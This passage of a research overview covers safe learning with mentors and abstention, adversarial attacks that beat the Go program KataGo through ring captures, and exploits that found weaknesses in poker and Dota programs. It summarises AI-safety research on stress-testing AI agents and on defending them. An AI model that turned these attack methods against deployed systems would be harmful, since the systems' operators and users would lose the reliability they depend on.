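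The two limits also use different error rates for *e*. The first uses the program's error rate in situations the expert gets into, and the second uses its error rate in situations the program itself gets into. A program may steer well in the middle of the road but be unable to get out of a ditch, even if any competent driver could. The program still has to learn how to recover, even when the environment allows it.

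Ross and colleagues proposed a training method for this, called DAgger. The developers first train the program on the expert's records. They then let it act, ask the expert what the right action was in each situation it reached, add these answers to the records, and train it again. After several rounds, the records cover the mistakes the program tends to make and how to correct them. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

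Later work has refined the first limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep the gap between its performance and the expert's from growing with *T*², even if it can consult the expert while acting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the gap need only grow in proportion to *T* if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program can use one rule throughout the task. This holds even in environments with traps, and with a common training method that needs only records of the expert's actions.

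The improvement comes from making errors rarer. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the program departs from the expert at any point in the run, which can be much smaller than the sum of the per-step error rates. An error that leads into a trap still ruins the rest of the run. If the expert acts partly at random, the growth with *T*² can return, but a condition similar to recoverability prevents it.

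### Asking before acting

DAgger's expert corrects mistakes after the program has made them, which is too late when the program faces the two doors. A mentor can help earlier, by choosing an action before the agent has tried it. Kosoy was among the first to prove a limit on regret for an agent with a mentor without assuming that the environment resets or has no traps.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It then works as follows:

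1. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and plans the best course of action under it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, and the agent lets the mentor act instead.
3. It watches what the mentor does and what happens next, updates the probabilities, and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.
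4. After a fixed number of steps, it picks a new hypothesis.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent has two hypotheses, one that hell is behind the left-hand door and one that it is behind the right-hand door. However clever it is, the agent can't work out alone which is true, so it delegates the choice to a mentor. A sensible mentor would never open the door to hell, so once the mentor opens the right-hand door, the agent discards the hypothesis that hell is there and doesn't need to ask again.

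Kosoy's mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking an optimal action in every state, but it needn't otherwise be skilful. In a bandit problem, where every action is safe, a mentor that chooses at random would qualify. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do badly, so the agent has to learn to do better by itself.

If the agent plans about *H* steps ahead, its regret is at most of order *H*^(3/4), and it delegates to the mentor about *H*^(1/4) times. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of at most 1,000, or 10% of the horizon, and ten delegations. With a horizon of 100 million, the limit on regret falls to 1% of the horizon, and the agent delegates 100 times. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Ten times as many hypotheses make the limit on regret roughly 30 times larger. The result also requires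 one of the hypotheses to describe the world and the mentor correctly.

### Learning from similar situations

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice and can't list every possible world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of how similar situations are.

Their agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe (any irreparable harm), which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's therefore has to shrink towards zero, not just its average risk per step.

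Similarity alone doesn't make this possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has its own right action, and the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one.

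Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, as it could under their assumptions, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough rule. Roughly, if an ordinary learner could learn the rule from examples when mistakes are harmless, then an agent that can ask for help can learn it when they aren't. The proof also needs an assumption called local generalisation: if the mentor chose an action in one situation, then the same action is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols,

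| μ(*s*, mentor's action in *s*) − μ(*s*, mentor's action in *s*′) | ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′),

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation *s*, and *L* sets how quickly advice from another situation *s*′ can become unreliable. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

The agent first chooses a default action using an ordinary learning algorithm trained on the mentor's answers. It then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is closer to the current one than a set threshold, the agent takes the default action. Otherwise it asks for help, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations, so that its default choices keep improving.

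Under this rule, the learning algorithm limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the threshold separately limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. If the threshold keeps the added risk of each disagreement below 0.1%, for example, 20 disagreements add at most 2% to the total risk.

The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might achieve by doing nothing useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a Markov decision process with traps. They measured regret by comparing separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a permanently good state and the agent a permanently bad one, the agent's regret therefore includes all the reward it missed. They proved that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly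 than time, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

Both quantities grow at most roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on questions works out as follows:

| Number of features | Questions as a share of all steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 43% |
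| 100 | 91% |

So the guarantee is weak when situations take many features to describe, because the agent may have to ask about every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions multiplies with each added feature. Plaut and colleagues expect some initial data to improve these figures a lot, since their agent starts with no knowledge.

### When the agent doesn't know that it should ask

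The 2025 guarantee requires the agent to measure the similarity between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The measure must also reflect differences in danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a detector that compared only sizes would treat spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same, and the agent would confidently apply the wrong advice.

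A few missed warnings can cause a disaster. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are in unfamiliar and dangerous situations, and its detector misses 5% of those. It will act alone in about five of them. If each has an even chance of ending in catastrophe, the agent gets through all five only about 3% of the time.

An adversary would look for situations that the detector misses. One version of the 2024 result holds even if an adversary chooses every situation in response to the agent's past behaviour, provided that the mentor's rule comes from a more restricted class. Asking for help can therefore work against an opponent in principle, but only if the detector is sound. KataGo rated its ring of stones as safe when the ring was close to capture. Even if it could have asked for help in positions it rated as dangerous, it probably would not have done so there.

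The mentor also has to be safe. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, so if the mentor causes a catastrophe in one run out of ten, the guarantee only brings the agent's risk close to 10%. The 2024 paper recommends using a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests avoiding the application if none exists.

A good mentor may also be too busy to answer right away. One person might supervise a single robot surgeon, but not thousands of agents that each need an answer within a second. An agent that has to wait for help needs something safe to do in the meantime.

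### Withdrawing without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a payoff of 0, or commits to a strategy it already has. Committing yields at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The strategy works in familiar situations, and its payoff can change only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent sees the result only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

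Many bandit algorithms start by trying every option once. Here, even one trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to a situation's distance from familiar ones, and that the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. The expected loss from committing without looking at the situation first is therefore infinite too.

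Caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut consider *T* rounds in which every situation is at distance *T*. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In the other, committing even once loses about *T* (taking *L* = 1). An agent that never commits avoids this loss but misses *T* points if it is in the first world. This is Heaven or Hell with an exit, and an agent that takes the exit avoids the disaster but never finds out whether it was right to leave.

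Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does well. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, which is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it. The agent abstains outside this region and commits inside it unless its results so far show that committing is harmful. The algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds whenever the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but this guarantee again weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

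All of this works only if abstaining is safe. A shopping agent can usually close the page without harm, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop, and a surgeon who withdraws halfway through an operation may do more damage than one who makes a small mistake.

### Limiting the stakes

An agent can also control how much it risks before it leaves. Ignoring any gains, suppose it makes 100 decisions, each with a 1% chance of failure, and each failure destroys whatever it has staked. If the agent stakes everything each time, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving, or about 37%. If it stakes 5% of what it has left each time, it keeps an average of 0.9995¹⁰⁰ of its resources, or about 95%. Even ten failures would leave it with about 60%.

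Average returns can hide this advantage. Suppose each success earns 2% of the stake. Over 100 decisions, staking everything multiplies the agent's resources by 2.65 on average, compared with 1.05 for staking 5%. But that average comes entirely from the 37% of runs that survive. Over 1,000 decisions, staking everything multiplies resources by about 17,000 on average, although the agent has only one chance in 23,000 of having anything left.

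Now suppose an adversary finds a weakness and raises the failure rate to 90%. Without gains, the results are:

| Failure rate | Stake per decision | Agent leaves | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Everything | Never | 37% |
| 1% | 5% | Never | 95% |
| 90% | Everything | Never | Almost nothing |
| 90% | 5% | Never | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | After three losses | 86% |

Small stakes protect well against chance, but against a persistent adversary they mainly give the agent time to react. If it notices the attack early and leaves, it keeps 86% of its resources. If it needs 20 losses to notice, it keeps only 36%, and if it never notices, it gradually loses nearly everything.

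An agent that leaves after three losses will sometimes abandon a harmless environment. At a failure rate of 1%, it has about an 8% chance of three or more losses in 100 decisions. It could instead leave only after three losses in a row, which happens by chance in about one run out of 10,000. Against the 90% attack, this rule still keeps about 84%.

But an adversary who knows the second rule can choose to cause failures only 10% of the time. It will then usually avoid three in a row, and the agent ends up with roughly 60%. Under the simpler rule, the agent never loses more than three stakes, whatever the adversary does. An agent that faces only chance can therefore use the second rule, while one that may face an opponent needs a firm limit on its total losses.

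Some decisions can't be tried on a small scale first. An agent can test a new supplier with one order in twenty, but it can't send 5% of a confidential email or perform 5% of an operation. In such cases, it has to get the decision right the first time, ask someone who can, or decline to act.

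## Experiments in Go: how a rare blind spot becomes a lost game

A Go program can't stake only part of a game or ask for help halfway through, so it has to get every decisive move right the first time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo against an attacker that had practised against it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human, although amateurs beat the attacker easily.

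### Training the attacker

KataGo chooses its moves in two stages. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it already plays much better than the best humans.

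KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker the same way, with two changes. First, the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it, which is called gray-box access. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

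The attacker began with a random network, so it would have lost almost every game to KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first successful attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules still favoured the attacker. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, a new attacker learned to capture rings of stones. Training this one took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

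### The attack, move by move

In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo played Black and the attacker played White:

- **Moves 1–10.** White opens badly. KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be well ahead.
- **Move 20.** White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and lets Black take the centre.
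- **Move 74.** White begins to use the "dead" stones. Black's stones around them join up into a ring, and over the next hundred or so moves White slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
- **Move 189.** White makes the capture unavoidable. Until then, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no way back.

A person who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

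The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move all five times.

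The attacker is a poor player in general. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points and by 65.5 points. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is also novice level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

These games also give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, since a better attacker might win even more often. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees at least half the wins. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against this attacker, so its exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

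### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the comments on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a string's liberties, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from its eastern neighbour, add one liberty of its own, and pass four on to the west.

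This works if the string is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can go all the way round and add the same liberties again. KataGo might then count 16 or 24 liberties for a ring that has eight, and would play elsewhere while its opponent filled them.

When Wu edited positions so that the ring no longer joined up, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the other important features stayed the same. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

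Part of Wu's explanation has since become less likely. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on passing information between neighbours, and it had the same weakness. But Wu also blamed a lack of examples, which could affect any type of network. A counting method that fails only on large rings is simpler than a correct one, and it gives the right answer in nearly every game KataGo plays against itself.

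### One game in a thousand, or nearly every game

Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he wrote, a notable case comes up only every few years. The estimate is rough, but KataGo's later training supports it. When its developers began a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from ring positions, its judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Rings must therefore have been much rarer in its earlier training.

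So against ordinary opponents, the flaw can lower KataGo's win rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points, or one game in 1,000. That assumes every ring turns a certain win into a loss. The real drop is probably smaller, because an ordinary opponent may not notice that the ring is in danger, or may not know how to capture it.

KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games against the trained attacker. Without the flaw, it would have won almost all of them, because the attacker played like a novice. The same weakness was therefore about a thousand times as harmful.

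Most of the increase comes from *p*, the chance of meeting the weak spot. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost, and even in those it had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. The attacker has also learned how to finish the capture, which raises *f*, the chance that KataGo fails once it meets the weak spot.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as the researchers knew, they were the first to exploit either of its weaknesses.

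### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. Wu spent hours choosing and editing examples by hand. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in all 400 games of one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in one published game the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side.

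Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu had expected something like this. The new training had mostly improved KataGo's judgement of positions close to the final capture. An opponent who made the capture inevitable many moves in advance could probably still succeed, because KataGo had to learn backwards from the end of the attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, they alternately trained an attacker against KataGo and KataGo against the attacker, for nine rounds. The third was the vision transformer, which played at about the level of top humans when given enough search. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

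| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
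| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computing power used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The 467% is so high because most of it went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack to the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer. Adapting an existing attacker to the May 2024 version took about 290 days on one graphics processor, or 0.7% of the computing power KataGo's training had used by then.

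All but one of these attackers captured rings. The exception, which had the 91% win rate in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo's practice with rings did not prevent this.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But protection reduced ordinary strength here too. The nine-round version lost 66% of its games against the unprotected KataGo it started from.

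KataGo has kept training since May 2024, so these scores don't show how often a new attacker would beat it today. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a head start of two stones, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a contest over territory with no fierce fighting. The match is evidence about KataGo's average-case performance but not about its worst case.

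### Learning between failures

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers' training took 18 times as much computing power as the defender's. With at least 16 visits, each new version of the defender could usually still beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest.

This is encouraging for an agent whose environment doesn't adapt to it. Suppose a flaw has 20 equally common variants, which together make the agent fail one task in 1,000. Each variant the developers repair permanently removes a twentieth of those failures. But an opponent who can switch variants will keep winning nearly every time until the developers have repaired all 20. In Go the number of variants is far larger, because rings differ in size, liberties and what lies inside them. People barely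 notice these differences when defending a ring, but what KataGo learned about one kind often didn't carry over to another.

Even in an environment with no adversary, someone has to notice a failure and turn it into training examples to fix the flaw. A flaw that shows up once in 1,000 games gives developers few examples. Wu had many only because training the attacker had produced them.

The experiments also favour the attacker by keeping KataGo frozen while the attacker practised. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead update itself while attackers are still learning. Every practice game would then show the program what the attacker was trying. But this works only if the attacker has to practise on the real system. Someone with a private copy of KataGo can lose thousands of games to it unobserved and then use the finished attack in a match.

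### What the other rules contribute

The search for a weakness accounts for most of the thousandfold difference, but the other unforgiving features of Go determine what happens once KataGo is in trouble. Because one result decides the whole game, KataGo gets no credit for leading for 188 moves. Scoring by the margin of victory would hardly help, though. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists games in which the attacker beat KataGo, playing without search, by between 106.5 and 137.5 points.

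An option to withdraw or ask for help would probably not have saved KataGo either if it relied on KataGo's own estimate of its chances of winning. Wang and colleagues found that this estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The last chance to save the game comes earlier, on average about six moves before the capture in 25 lost games and about eight in another 25 in which KataGo used ten million visits per move. If KataGo could call a human expert whenever its estimate fell below 90%, the expert would usually arrive too late. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles, so the call might occasionally come in time.

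The expert would help a lot if called earlier. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. KataGo could call the expert whenever a large ring appeared, however safe the ring seemed. Wang and colleagues describe such rings as very uncommon in normal play, so this rule would interrupt few ordinary games. It resembles the mentor theorems, in which an agent calls its mentor because a situation is unfamiliar rather than because it looks dangerous. But nobody knew to watch for rings before the attack, and the rule would not have stopped the attacker that won by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

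Taking back moves could help more, if KataGo could go back far enough and had time to reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly with ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier, weaker attacker while using 1,600 visits. They returned to the last position in each game where KataGo could still win and gave it 500,000 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them. Against the final attacker, a billion visits weren't enough in any of the five positions they tried. A player that could actually take back moves would also have already seen the ring captured, so it wouldn't need to foresee the capture.

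### Does a large lead protect?

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won every time.

Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost never lose to anyone. For comparison, Shin started the deciding game against KataGo with a two-stone advantage, which 信報財經新聞 put at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. At the same rate per stone, nine stones would be worth about 80 points.

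The evidence is thin, however. The paper doesn't say how many handicap games were played, and it illustrates only one with a nine-stone handicap. In that game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141, but so loosely that KataGo could easily have saved it. This evidence is enough to show that KataGo can lose despite a very large lead, but not how often it does.

The lead fails to protect the player because it consists of points on the same board, and capturing a large ring of stones can shift the score by more than 80 points. An agent with money in a separate account is better protected, unless the weakness can also be used to empty that account.

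A lead may even make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo ignores some of the attacker's moves in the centre because it is already so strong there. At one stage of training, the attacker beat later versions of KataGo but increasingly lost to a much earlier, weaker one. The researchers think the weaker version won because it played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of these happened to save its stones. It doesn't seem to have been any better at recognising the danger.

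### An easy case or a special one?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to build a robust program. KataGo is far better than humans on average, its opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and it already trains by playing against an opponent. In image recognition, protection against attacks can reduce ordinary accuracy, but in Go robustness and ordinary playing strength don't fundamentally conflict, since perfect play would be best for both. If three defences fail under these conditions, they argue, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

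Go programs might also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little by exploring strange positions. If so, the result may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Some commenters on forum posts about the attack doubted that it mattered much. One called it mainly of academic interest and expected new training to fix the weakness, but by May 2024 it had not. Another asked when such failures matter, and pointed out that once developers had fixed this weakness, people might never find another because they have little incentive to look.

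The experiments strongly support the view that a determined attacker will find something, at least in programs like KataGo. Wu's estimate that the flaw did almost no harm while nobody was looking for it supports the commenters' point about incentives, and the experiments don't contradict that point. But it is hard to predict who will start looking. In KataGo's first three years, the prospect of winning at Go gave nobody enough reason to search it for such a weakness. The people who eventually did wanted to learn about AI safety and had no stake in the games.

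## Experiments in poker and team video games: exploitable programs that still win

Poker and Go are both zero-sum. But a game of Go has a single result, while a poker match consists of many hands with separate stakes, and players can fold hands they dislike. Researchers have found very large weaknesses in poker programs that did well against every opponent they faced.

### The price of a hand

Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game. Before seeing any cards, one player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can match the other's bet (call), increase it (raise) or give up the hand (fold). If a player folds, the other wins everything bet so far. If nobody folds, the player with the better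 cards wins.

In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, whatever happened before, so neither can lose more than that in one hand. Even a player with no skill can limit its average loss to 0.75 big blinds per hand against any opponent by folding every hand, because it then loses one big blind half the time and half a big blind otherwise. By comparison, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 0.05 big blinds per hand a sizable margin.

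### Local best response

Hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for researchers to compute the best response to a program's strategy. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called local best response (LBR). It can't see the program's cards, but it can look up how likely the program would be to fold, call or raise with any cards it might hold. LBR plays each hand as follows:

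1. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. For each action open to it, LBR calculates its average gain, assuming that the program may fold in reply but that nobody will bet again after that.
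4. It takes the best action, or folds if every other action would lose money on average.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and LBR has a 55% chance of winning. Checking (betting nothing) is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 chips. If LBR bets 10 and the program would fold 40% of the time, LBR's chance of winning the remaining hands might fall to 45%, because the program folds its weaker cards. The bet is then worth

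0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips,

so LBR bets.

LBR plays real hands under the normal rules, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response and are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound can be much too low, because LBR is greedy and its bets may make the program fold before the pot has grown. LBR won 0.76 big blinds per hand from a program called Slumbot when it had 56 bet sizes available from the first round, but 3.76 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds.

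### Second and third place

Slumbot came second in the 2016 competition and Act1 came third. Slumbot lost an average of only 0.012 big blinds per hand to the winner, and Act1 lost 0.017 per hand against the other two. Yet LBR won up to 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot and 3.30 from Act1. Lisý and Bowling also tested two older competition programs and found, with 97.5% confidence, that all four could lose more than 3.18 per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. They couldn't test the 2016 winner but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

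The weakness came mostly from how these programs simplify the game. Their developers group similar hands and compute a strategy that treats each group as a single hand. LBR doesn't group hands, so it can profit from the differences between hands in the same group. It needed only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in, to get most of its winnings.

Without the grouping, a program could still be exploited through bet sizes its strategy didn't cover. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but had a strategy for only those two bet sizes. LBR lost to it when restricted to the same sizes but won 2.40 per hand when it could use others.

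Human experts seem to have found much less to exploit. In 2015, four professionals beat Claudico, a program that relied on similar simplifications, by 0.091 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands, about a fortieth of what LBR won from the competition programs. The comparison is loose because nobody has published an LBR result for Claudico. A possible explanation for the gap is that the professionals saw only Claudico's bets and the cards it showed at the end of some hands, while LBR could look up what a program would do with every possible hand.

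### What leaving would save

Slumbot plays a precomputed strategy however badly a match is going. Suppose it could leave instead. From the spread of its results against LBR, a loss of 4 big blinds per hand would stand out from bad luck after roughly 130 hands. In a match of 3,000 hands, the losses would be approximately:

| Response to the attack | Loss in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Keep playing | 12,000 |
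| Fold every hand after the first 130 | 2,700 |
| Leave after 130 hands | 520 |

As in the earlier example of stakes and withdrawal, a patient opponent can get around such a rule unless the agent also limits its total losses. If the opponent took only 0.4 big blinds per hand and results varied just as much through luck, Slumbot would need about 13,000 hands to detect the exploitation and would have lost about 5,200 big blinds by then. An opponent that takes a tenth as much per hand therefore wins ten times as much before detection, provided the match lasts long enough.

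### Winning and being hard to exploit

Head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even "always rock" ties on average with random play. Moravčík and colleagues call the relationship between the two measures "indiscernible" in a simpler form of hold'em with fixed bet sizes, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. In no-limit hold'em, Slumbot and Act1 were within 0.02 big blinds per hand of each other in direct play, but LBR won 0.7 big blinds more per hand from Slumbot than from Act1.

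Their own program, DeepStack, was the first to do well on both measures:

| Program | Most that LBR won (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4.68 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.02 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3.30 |
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |
| DeepStack | Nothing: LBR lost more than 0.35 |

Each time DeepStack has to act, it computes a new strategy for the actual cards and bets, rather than following a complete strategy computed in advance. Between decisions, it stores the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far, and the most that the opponent should be able to expect to win with each pair. It then looks for a strategy that keeps the opponent within those limits, searching only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

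Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method's exploitability is less than

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, *T* is the number of rounds of calculation per decision, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more calculation can therefore make the exploitability as small as desired. But the guarantee doesn't cover the version that actually played, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

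LBR's failure to beat DeepStack doesn't prove that DeepStack has no weakness. Under the same restriction on bet sizes, LBR also lost 0.54 per hand to the program that distinguished every hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09.

DeepStack won 0.49 big blinds per hand against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands. Claudico had lost to different players, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that DeepStack's developers made it harder to exploit without weakening its ordinary play, unlike the KataGo defence that lost most of its games to the unprotected program.

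### More recent programs

Many recent results still come from head-to-head matches. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a program on a single graphics processor to play about as well as a newer version of Slumbot. This result doesn't show which of the two is easier to exploit.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.204 big blinds per hand to GTO Wizard, a strong program that aims at unbeatable play. In one hand, the model held three fours but misread its cards as worthless. GPT-5.5 lost 0.132 per hand on its own and 0.057 when Li and colleagues gave it advice written by expert players for each situation. All these losses are well below what a player would lose by folding every hand, but GTO Wizard didn't try to exploit the models' particular mistakes,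 and an opponent that did might win much more.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did train opponents to exploit a program, Solly, which plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game of rising bids. The opponents earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. An opponent that won every round with a successful bid would have earned 2 per round. As with LBR, these figures are only minimums for Solly's exploitability.

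### OpenAI Five against the public

The poker experiments compare ordinary opponents with one that can look up a program's strategy. OpenAI tested a case in between, in which a large crowd of people tried to beat a program by playing against it. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against itself and controlled a whole team.

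An earlier program for one-on-one games had already shown that a crowd can help find ways to beat a strong program. In August 2017 it beat one top professional 10–0 and another 6–0, and the second called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play it however they liked. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of winning trick that they found in more than 1,000 games. One was to lure dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map until the program's tower fell.

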